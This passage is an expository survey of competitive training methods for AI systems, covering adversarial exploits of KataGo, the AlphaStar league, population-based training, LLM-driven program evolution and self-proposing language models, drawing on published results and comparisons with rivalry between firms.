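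The second exploiter uses an attack unrelated to scoring. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often reverses that forecast only one move before losing the ring.

A Go program plays better when it considers more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans, yet the exploiter won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million positions, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the exploiter still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the exploiter took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

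Amateurs beat this exploiter easily, which completes a cycle: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the exploiter, and the exploiter beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues took this cycle as evidence against the idea that cycles fade among very strong players. The spinning-top picture may still describe players who try to play well in general, which the exploiter was not trained to do.

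People can also use the trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the exploiter's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have used the trick against several more programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

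### Attempts to close the hole

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won almost no games. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. For the second, they alternated between training KataGo and training an exploiter for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest exploiter. For the third, they trained a new program from scratch, using a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of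 the board. They then trained new exploiters against each resulting program. The first two rows below come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
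| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last exploiter in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained exploiter | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained exploiter | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to the training in February 2024. The May 2024 version still lost most of its games against another ring attack.

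The defences had some effect. The separately trained exploiter almost never won against the nine-round program once that program searched 4,096 positions, although the last exploiter in the series still did well even when the program searched many more. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little compute. But small changes to the ring's size or shape, or to the stones inside it, made the attack work again. People hardly notice these changes, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

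Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical. The nine-round experiment suggests that the defender would need a lot of computation too, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. More efficient ways of finding weaknesses could change that. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which cites the KataGo attack's win rate of over 97 per cent, presents a method called MADRID that searches for situations a trained policy handles badly, without training an exploiter. If something similar worked in Go, designers could train against many more attacks with the same amount of computation.

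Wu's repairs are a fair example of selective intervention. He changed well under 1 per cent of the self-play games, and only to address faults he knew about. Each repair worked on its target but did little for variants he was unaware of.

### Whether an unusual weakness matters

These weaknesses did not make KataGo worse at ordinary Go. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses before. A program that beats everyone who plays normally has clearly learned a great deal, and it seems harsh to judge it by a trick that took thousands of days of processor time to find.

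A program's worst case can be a poor measure of its skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one fatal line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a perfect exploiter, so they are equally exploitable, though the first is obviously the better player. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how hard the exploiter is to train. By that measure, KataGo is far better than a program that resigns, but finding its weakness still took only about a seventh of the compute used to train KataGo.

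An online essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, takes the opposite view, that the programs aren't superhuman if strong humans can beat the strongest of them. That goes too far, since the humans win with one trick and not by reading the board better in general, but the essay is right that "superhuman" has to specify the opponents. KataGo's rating is an average over the players it meets, and before 2022 almost none of them built rings on purpose. Once the trick is public, anyone can learn it, so users can no longer predict KataGo's results from its games against the ordinary pool of opponents.

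Self-play therefore passes the outside test for productive rivalry on average strength but fails it on the worst case. The failure is informative for the economists' question because it points to a difference from open markets, where an established firm has to worry about newcomers who profit from its mistakes. Ordinary self-play has no equivalent of these newcomers, because the opponent has the same habits as the learner.

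### Rivals that share a blind spot

A contest penalizes a mistake only if the opponent can exploit it. When both players use the same network, they misjudge a ring of stones in the same way. The player who could capture the ring rarely tries, so the player who built it rarely loses because of it, and training has little to correct. Random noise helps with mistakes that a few odd moves will expose, but attacking a ring takes a long series of moves that both players judge to be bad.

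This explanation is plausible but unproven. Tseng and colleagues reached it mainly by elimination. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks use a local rule to evaluate whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings, but the transformer had the same weakness. That left training against a single, identical opponent as a likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues also said the problem might lie in deep learning more generally. The nine-round experiment gives some support to that second possibility, because KataGo repeatedly faced an opponent that built rings on purpose and still did not learn to handle rings in general.

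The exploiters in that experiment also had a common origin, since each one started as a copy of the last. They kept producing variations of the same attack, and KataGo learned to beat the ones it had met. The exploiter that won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move came from an earlier branch that had not yet learned to use rings. It developed a different kind of ring, which nine rounds of training against related exploiters had not prepared KataGo to beat.

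Separate ownership doesn't guarantee that kind of difference. Different teams built Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, and trained them in separate runs, but all three have the ring weakness. They differ in detail, since the exploiter trained on KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The three share a training method, and human amateurs, who learned the game another way, don't have the weakness.

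A firm that sets identical divisions against each other should therefore expect them to miss the same things, but independent firms in a market could do so too if they had all learned in the same way. The useful difference between rivals is in how they learned, and a single owner can arrange for them to learn differently. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest training against populations of varied opponents, as in the AlphaStar league, to find such weaknesses before an outsider does.

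## The AlphaStar league: rivals whose job is not to win

AlphaStar is a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained it in 2019 with the kind of varied population that the Go researchers later recommended. Its *league* was a pool of learners and their frozen past versions. Most of the learners were exploiters. In effect, DeepMind tried to add to training the hostile newcomers that ordinary self-play lacks.

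### Why StarCraft II defeats plain self-play

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The game runs in real time, and much of what the opponent does is hidden. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game lasts thousands of steps, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it won.

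Units in StarCraft II counter one another somewhat as in rock-paper-scissors, so strategies often beat one another in cycles, and a learner can lose the ability to beat older versions of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls this forgetting.

Exploration is also harder than in Go. Suppose a learner has become good at fighting with ground units. Switching to aircraft takes a long and precise series of steps, and a clumsy attempt usually loses, so training pushes the learner back towards ground units. Aircraft then look worse and worse because the learner doesn't practise with them, even if they would win when used well. A few random actions are very unlikely to break this pattern.

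### Playing against the past

*Fictitious self-play* deals with forgetting by training the learner against all its past versions equally often, so it has to do well against the older versions as well as the latest. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new policy is a best response to that mixture. In practice, the learner wastes many games on old versions that it beats almost every time.

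*Prioritised fictitious self-play* spends more games on difficult opponents. If the learner beats opponent *B* with probability *x_B*, it meets *B* next with probability

P(*B*) = *f*(*x_B*) / Σ *f*(*x_C*)

where the sum runs over all the candidates *C*. The usual choice is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

Suppose the league has 100 frozen players. The learner beats 99 of them 95 per cent of the time, but beats the last only 10 per cent of the time. Under uniform selection, it meets the last player in 1 per cent of its games. Under the prioritised rule with *p* = 2, that rises to 77 per cent. Uniform selection trains for a good average, while the prioritised rule comes closer to training for the worst case, which is where KataGo failed.

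Struggling learners instead use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.5 and so favours opponents of about their own strength.

### Main agents and exploiters

The league trained twelve learners at once. DeepMind wanted the three main agents, one for each race, to play well against everybody. The other nine were exploiters.

| Learner | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards |
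|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with earlier versions as practice when it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

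DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws. But the reward is still zero-sum, and an exploiter gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It helps the main agent only because the designer restricts whom it plays. A main exploiter never has to play the rest of the league, so it can succeed with a trick that would lose to those other agents.

A reset returns an exploiter to its starting policy, which imitates human players. An exploiter that has found one good trick could otherwise keep refining it, and the reset gives it a chance to find a different one. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate in *TStarBot-X* that the main exploiters were reset about once a day and the league exploiters about every two days.

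The run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. All twelve learners had the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of it went to exploiters that DeepMind never intended to enter in matches against people.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simpler setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10 billion training steps. They rated the main agents on an Elo scale on which a bot that does nothing scores 0. The test opponents were 40 early players from the full league and agents trained on 17 hand-picked strategies.

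They also measured *relative population performance*, which compares whole leagues. It is the expected score of one league against another when each side chooses which player to send out, possibly at random, and both choose as well as possible. A league with a gap in its defences does badly, because the other side will choose players that exploit it.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
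|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

On this scale, a lead of 284 points means winning about three games in four. The test somewhat favours the full league, since about a third of the opponents were league exploiters, and only the full league had trained against that kind of player. Main exploiters alone still added 153 points.

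A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by taking each agent's lowest win rate against any past version and averaging it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | about 70% |
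| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced agents almost as strong as the mixture did, but on average they lost to at least one of their own earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this forgetting but produced much weaker agents. The mixture kept the speed of self-play and avoided most of the forgetting.

In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main exploiters also became less successful against the main agents as training went on. Both results suggest that the main agents became harder to exploit, at least for exploiters that began from similar imitations of human play.

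### Results against people

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The program had to move a camera around the map as people do, and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the European server.

The blind matches tested AlphaStar's average strength. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such matches do not directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The attack on KataGo relied on this kind of repeated play. Vinyals and colleagues had cut short an earlier round of games because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous. Garisto (2019) quotes the computer scientist Dave Churchill, who thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. The professional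 player Grzegorz Komincz also said he could still spot weaknesses.

The final agents were less varied than the league that produced them. Han and colleagues reviewed the published games and found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built only four kinds of fighting unit in all its matches against other Zerg players. Exploiters can expose a main agent to many strategies without making it use many itself.

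### Leagues on a smaller budget

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce the league for one race on one map, with learners that processed data about one-thirtieth as fast as AlphaStar's. In several attempts at a faithful copy, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few kinds of unit.

The resets were part of the trouble. AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from human play and catch up with the main agents within about a day. Tencent's imitation of human play was weaker and its training slower, so its exploiters could hardly catch up after a reset. Matching AlphaStar's training period would have taken more than ten days each time.

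Han and colleagues therefore gave some exploiters different starting points, each tuned on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that beat the main agent in 20 to 50 per cent of games. Always continuing from the strongest exploiter had backfired, because it could fill the league with similar exploiters and abruptly change the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. Besides these changes, the program used some hand-written rules about which units to build and a limit on how fast policies could change. After training for 57 days on 144 graphics processors, it won 35 of 36 games against four expert players.

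Even that is too slow for a studio whose game changes every day. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the exploiter's training by using the main agent's estimate of its own prospects. After each action, the exploiter gets a small extra reward that is larger when this estimate is lower, so it gets feedback before the game ends. In the fighting game For Honor, this produced 16 successful exploiters in 100 hours, compared with 13 for the ordinary method. The best main agent from the faster league won 66 to 80 per cent of its duels against main agents trained with three other kinds of exploiter.

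Common ownership makes it possible to read a rival's private forecasts, an advantage independent firms don't normally have. Reading them would probably have helped little against KataGo, whose estimated chance of winning stayed high until just before it lost the ring. Bairamian and colleagues kept the extra reward small partly because such estimates can be wrong.

### Leagues and plain self-play since 2025

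More recent results make it less clear how often a designer needs a league. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) did over 7,000 training runs on five games small enough that they could calculate exactly how exploitable each policy was. Methods based on fictitious play did no better than ordinary gradient methods. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a strong program for the board game Stratego that combines self-play from scratch with search and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

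*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports the closest counterexample to AlphaStar. Generals.io, like StarCraft, is a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Seven days of plain self-play on four graphics processors produced a program that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those long matches gave the humans far more chance to find a weakness than AlphaStar's opponents had. But all armies in Generals.io are of the same kind, so a learner has fewer counter-strategies to forget than in StarCraft.

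Prioritised play does not reliably remove exploitable weaknesses either. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared four training methods in a simple fighting game with strong cycles. The prioritised method beat the other three head to head, but when exploiters were trained against each method, it was not significantly harder to exploit than the two versions of plain self-play. All four methods were only roughly tuned, so this is weak evidence about which is best, but as with KataGo, winning more matches did not mean being harder to exploit.

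Several current leagues get their variety by using ready-made opponents instead of by training exploiters. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) mixes prioritised play against past versions of the agent with games against scripted bots. In *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a poker program trains against past versions of itself and hand-made players with typical human faults, so that it learns to take advantage of weak play.

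Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones against past versions of themselves and a fixed pool of drones that had learned in other ways, some without observing any opponents. In simulated four-drone races, drones trained in this league finished more races than drones trained only against their past versions (fictitious self-play), with an average lap of 4.96 seconds instead of 5.06. The league-trained drones had some advantage because the test races included the same two types of drone from the fixed pool that they had trained against. In five real one-against-one races with a five-time Swiss champion, the league-trained drone finished every time, while the champion completed 53 per cent of the course on average.

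### What the designer supplied

AlphaStar depended heavily on human players. Before the league began, its networks learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22 per cent, and this training alone rated them above 84 per cent of players. During the league, a penalty kept each learner close to this imitation. In some games, the main agents also received extra rewards for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a particular human had.

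Vinyals and colleagues added these uses of human data one at a time, again in the simpler setting with main agents only:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Competition without human data | 149 |
| Imitation without competition | 936 |
| Competition starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human data, the learner was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in bot, which scored 418. Competition raised the score from imitation by only 84 points when the learners were free to drift away from human play, but by about 600 when the designer kept them close to it. Much of the variety that made competition productive therefore came from thousands of people outside the league who had worked out different ways to play.

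DeepMind also chose the roles, the mix of opponents and the conditions for a reset. These rules ran automatically once training began, so the designer did not have to judge each case as Wu did when he repaired KataGo. But DeepMind found rules that worked only after earlier attempts, including fictitious self-play, which it had found insufficient.

The resets would be hard to copy in a firm. A main exploiter that beats all three main agents loses everything it has learned since its last reset. Managers who expected the owner to break up their division as soon as it succeeded would have good reason to hold back, much as Williamson's managers do. AlphaStar's exploiters did not hold back, because their training rewarded them for winning the current game regardless of the reset that would follow.

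## Population-based training: competing to be copied

The AlphaStar league regularly erased what its exploiters had learned. Population-based training erases only the learners doing badly and replaces them with copies of the ones doing well. The learners compete to be copied and never have to play against each other. A learner whose copies fill three places in the population gets three times as much computing power for further training as a learner that fills one.

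### How losers copy winners

Gradient steps adjust a network's parameters, but somebody has to choose the hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training run. One of these is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. A common way to find good settings is to train many learners in parallel with different settings and keep the best learner, but this uses most of the computing power on learners that are discarded. The settings also stay fixed or follow a preset schedule, although a learning rate that works well early in training often works badly later.

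Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the learners copy one another partway through. In their experiments with games, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Between 10 and 80 learners start training in parallel, each with its own random parameters and settings.
2. Each learner trains alone for a stretch of 1 to 10 million actions.
3. The program scores the learner on the measure the designer cares about, such as its average result over its last ten games.
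4. A learner in the bottom 20 per cent discards its parameters and settings and copies those of a random learner in the top 20 per cent.
5. The program multiplies each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and the learner returns to step 2.

The score in step 3 doesn't have to be one that gradient steps can improve directly. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained GANs this way, they selected on a picture-quality score from a separate image classifier. They reported results with a different classifier, because a population that competes on one score for long enough may overfit to it. The best GAN's score from the second classifier rose from 6.45 to 6.89 (higher is better).

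When 40 learners trained without copying each other, the best one averaged 93 per cent of human performance across 15 three-dimensional mazes and puzzles. With copying, the best one averaged 106 per cent. In a smaller test on four of these tasks, copying both parameters and settings beat copying only one of them on three tasks. In one maze, learners scored 96 when they copied both, 82 when they copied only settings, 74 when they copied only parameters, and 82 when they copied neither.

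Part of the benefit comes from spreading good luck. A learner that stumbles on a reward early gets copied, and the whole population then starts from its discovery. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that populations can improve results significantly even when nobody tunes the settings, in a field where identical learners often get very different results from different random starts.

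### Capture the flag with evolved rewards

In the capture-the-flag mode of the video game Quake III Arena, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents to play it, and *Science* published the work in 2019. The agents played each other two against two on randomly generated maps, usually with players of similar strength, and also competed to be copied.

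In a five-minute game with thousands of actions, the final result gives little information about which actions helped. Agents that trained by self-play with only that result as a reward learned nothing. So each agent also had an internal reward, a table that gave a number to each of 13 events, such as picking up the enemy flag or being tagged by an opponent (which sends a player back to base). Gradient steps trained each agent to earn more internal reward, while the copying step compared agents on their estimated chance of winning. The agent that lost this comparison copied the winner's policy, settings and reward table, and each copied setting and reward value then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth.

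Over 450,000 games, the population reduced the reward for picking up the flag and doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other side score. An agent that collected internal reward without winning matches would eventually be replaced, so the slower competition between agents kept each agent's faster learning directed at winning.

A test without opponents gives some idea of what each part contributed. Pairs of identical agents, which had not trained on this version of the game, fetched flags on maps they had never seen.

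| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, network with fast and slow parts | 37 |

The population and the evolved rewards together added 14 flags, and the better network added another 14. The first gain combines two effects, because the population supplied varied teammates and opponents as well as better agents to copy.

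*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament with 40 human players in which pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents also reacted faster, responding to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, so DeepMind trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21 per cent of games against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12 per cent.

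Persistent opponents did better, as they had against KataGo. Two professional games testers played the original agents on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers had drawn the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of games. The agents probably still had their habits, but the random maps made those habits harder to study.

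### Greed and the loss of variety

Copying winners reduces variety. With ten learners, the 20 per cent rule overwrites two in each round. If A, B and all their descendants stay ahead of the rest, the number of learners from other families falls from eight to six, then four, then two, and after four rounds every learner descends from A or B. Any of the eight lost families might have overtaken them later, but copying can't bring a lost family back.

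Random changes to the settings slowly restore some variety. If every surviving learner has a learning rate ten times too low, a line of descent needs at least 13 increases of 20 per cent to recover, and it has to avoid elimination along the way.

Rankings change during real training, so the process takes longer than four rounds, but the result is the same. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for a GAN population and an Atari population, and in both, every final learner descended from a single initial one. Several large families lasted a long time before one took over, which suggests that the search explored more than one promising approach.

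Larger populations lose variety more slowly. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, ten learners that copied one another scored 5,509, no better than the 5,635 scored by ten that trained separately. With 80 learners, copying raised the score from 6,506 to 9,001.

The selection is also greedy: it favours whatever scores best now. Long gradient steps make fast progress but keep overshooting, so lowering the learning rate, which shortens the steps, raises accuracy immediately but slows later progress. Suppose two learners are both at 60 per cent accuracy. The first has its learning rate cut, jumps to 66 and will level off at 71. The second keeps its rate, reaches 62 and would eventually reach 76. If the program compares them at this point, it may overwrite the second learner with a copy of the first.

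Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found this happening and split the population into groups with different goals. Members of the greedy group still compete on current accuracy, while members of a parent group compete on how quickly their parameters improve under the greedy group's settings. To measure this, an extra learner called an evaluator copies a parent member's parameters, adopts the settings of the greedy group's leader and trains for a while. The program compares the evaluator's progress with that of other evaluators over a stretch where they had similar accuracy. If an evaluator improves significantly faster than the greedy leader, the leader copies the evaluator's parameters. Further groups can supply parameters to the parent group in the same way.

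A high learning rate can now survive in the parent group, because it produces parameters that improve quickly once the greedy group's lower rate takes over. Dalibard and Jaderberg tested the grouped method against the ordinary one on ImageNet with 50 learners, then trained a new network on the learning-rate schedule each had found. The ordinary method's schedule gave 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.5 per cent for the grouped method's and 76.6 per cent for one that experts had tuned by hand. With 22 learners, the grouped method still reached 76.0 per cent.

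The remedy assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. That is plausible, but it is the designer's forecast rather than something the learners discover. On ImageNet, the method also used 50 learners to match an already known schedule. It is more useful where nobody knows a good schedule, and on two simulated walking tasks it learned faster and scored higher than both the ordinary method and random search. For small populations, *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* describes PB2, which replaces random changes to the settings with choices from bandit theory, the mathematics of trying several options while favouring those that give the best results.

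### Language models that evolve programs

The same kind of selection can work on computer programs, with a language model proposing the changes. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. The system then takes a program from its database, asks language models to modify it, and runs and scores the result. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database.

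If the database kept only the highest scorers, the descendants of one or two early leaders would soon fill it. AlphaEvolve therefore uses techniques that keep the candidates varied. An *island* model divides the database into pools that develop mostly separately, with occasional migration between them. A leader on one island can't displace programs on another until a copy arrives. *MAP-Elites* sorts programs into cells by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best program in each cell. If the ten learners in the earlier example had occupied ten different cells, copies of A and B that behaved like their parents could have competed for only two of them. The other eight families would have survived despite their lower scores and could have supplied ideas later.

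*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, tested how much this protection helps on AlphaEvolve's problems. One problem is to fit circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. MAP-Elites and the choice of which islands exchange programs were both important for beating AlphaEvolve.

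The margins are tiny, however. For 32 circles, the best total was 2.93956 against AlphaEvolve's 2.93794, a difference of about 0.06 per cent. AlphaEvolve did better on two hexagon-packing problems. The tests are good evidence that variety helps this kind of search get past a plateau, but weaker evidence about harder problems, where the score may be harder to compute.

### Rival programs in Core War

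AlphaEvolve evaluates programs against a fixed score, whereas *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolves them against each other. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory, and each tries to crash the others while it keeps running. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, and others copy themselves or scan for enemies. At each moment, the surviving warriors split a fixed reward equally, so a warrior gains by outlasting its rivals.

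As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues had a language model evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96 per cent of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28 per cent, so most were specialised against one opponent.

They then ran 96 longer contests, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the language model evolved a new warrior to defeat frozen copies of earlier champions. The average new warrior beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors absent from its training, so this rivalry passes the outside test. Facing the last ten champions instead of only the latest one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 per cent, much as playing against past versions reduced forgetting in AlphaStar.

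Across the 96 runs, the warriors' behaviour grew more alike, measured by their results against human-written warriors, but their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar eyes. The effect is weak and appears only in the combined data. At the rate they observed, full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

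The runs never copied from each other, so this loss of variety differs from the one in population-based training. It may not be a loss at all if one general style of play is best in Core War. The runs may also have grown alike because the same language model wrote every warrior, although its code would then probably have converged too. Either way, keeping the learners separate did not keep them different, just as separately built Go programs shared the ring weakness.

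The search still had to protect variety within each run. It used MAP-Elites, which sorted warriors into cells by how many parallel processes they started and how much of the memory they touched. When Kumar and colleagues put all candidates in a single cell, so that every newcomer competed with the overall best, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

### What the designer supplied

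Population-based training tunes settings automatically, but the designer still chooses which settings can vary, their starting ranges, how many learners to run, how often to compare them and, most importantly, the score that determines which learners are copied. Comparing learners too early rewards quick gains, and Dalibard and Jaderberg sometimes had to adjust by hand how long their parent groups trained before evaluation.

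The capture-the-flag agents' rewards could evolve only within limits. DeepMind listed the 13 events and gave each one the right sign from the start, positive for capturing a flag and negative for being tagged. Later changes only scaled these numbers up or down, so they could never turn a penalty into a reward.

The forced copying would be a serious problem in a firm. Williamson thought that divisions innovate less when they expect to share the gains with sister divisions, and in population-based training everything the winner has learned is copied with nothing given in return. As with the resets in AlphaStar, this does not make the learners hold back. Copying a learner is also exact and takes almost no compute, while much of what a successful division knows is hard to write down.

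In program search, most of the designer's work is defining the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes scientists who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and rewards that would guide the search to valid solutions. The evolutionary loop ran automatically, but people kept revising its goal.

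## Language models that set and solve their own problems

Scientists who use AlphaEvolve still have to choose its problems, but a language model can also set its own. It writes problems in one role, the *proposer*, and tries to solve them in another, the *solver*. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems that the solver finds difficult but not impossible, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. The proposer and solver start as copies of one model, and in some systems they remain one model throughout, which makes this the closest case to a single AI competing with itself.

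Language models usually learn to solve problems by training on ones with known answers, which people have to write or collect. A model that writes its own problems could in principle keep training after those run out, but it still needs a way to check its answers. Some systems check by running code, and others treat the model's most common answer to a problem as correct.

### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

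Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles, with different instructions for each. Every task involves a short program in the language Python, an input, and the output that the program produces from it. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. For the first two kinds of task, a round of training goes like this:

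1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program and input.
2. The system runs the program twice. It keeps the task only if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and avoids a list of risky software packages.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and a gradient step updates the parameters they share.

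The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If it gets a share *r* of its attempts right, the proposer earns

1 − *r* if *r* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *r* is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the proposer's reward is 0.25 for a task solved six times and 0.75 for one solved twice. The reward is highest, at 0.875, for a task solved only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty. When the solver succeeds on some attempts but not all, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1, leaving aside the penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, so the contest is in effect zero-sum. Neither gets any reward for an impossible task, so the proposer can't win simply by setting one.

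Zhao and colleagues tested the results on programming and mathematics problems that people had written, which gives a measure independent of the contest. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code raised its average score from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent and its mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. Its new average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. A weaker model from the Llama family gained only 3.2 points. The "zero" in the name refers only to this extra stage of training, since all the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

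Rivalry explains little of the improvement. In a test with a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver's role raised it to 45.4. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practice on problems that Python had checked, without any reward for setting hard ones. Leaving the proposer's role untrained lowered the average by 1.4 points, whereas hiding earlier tasks from the proposer, which made it harder to write something different, lowered it by 3.0.

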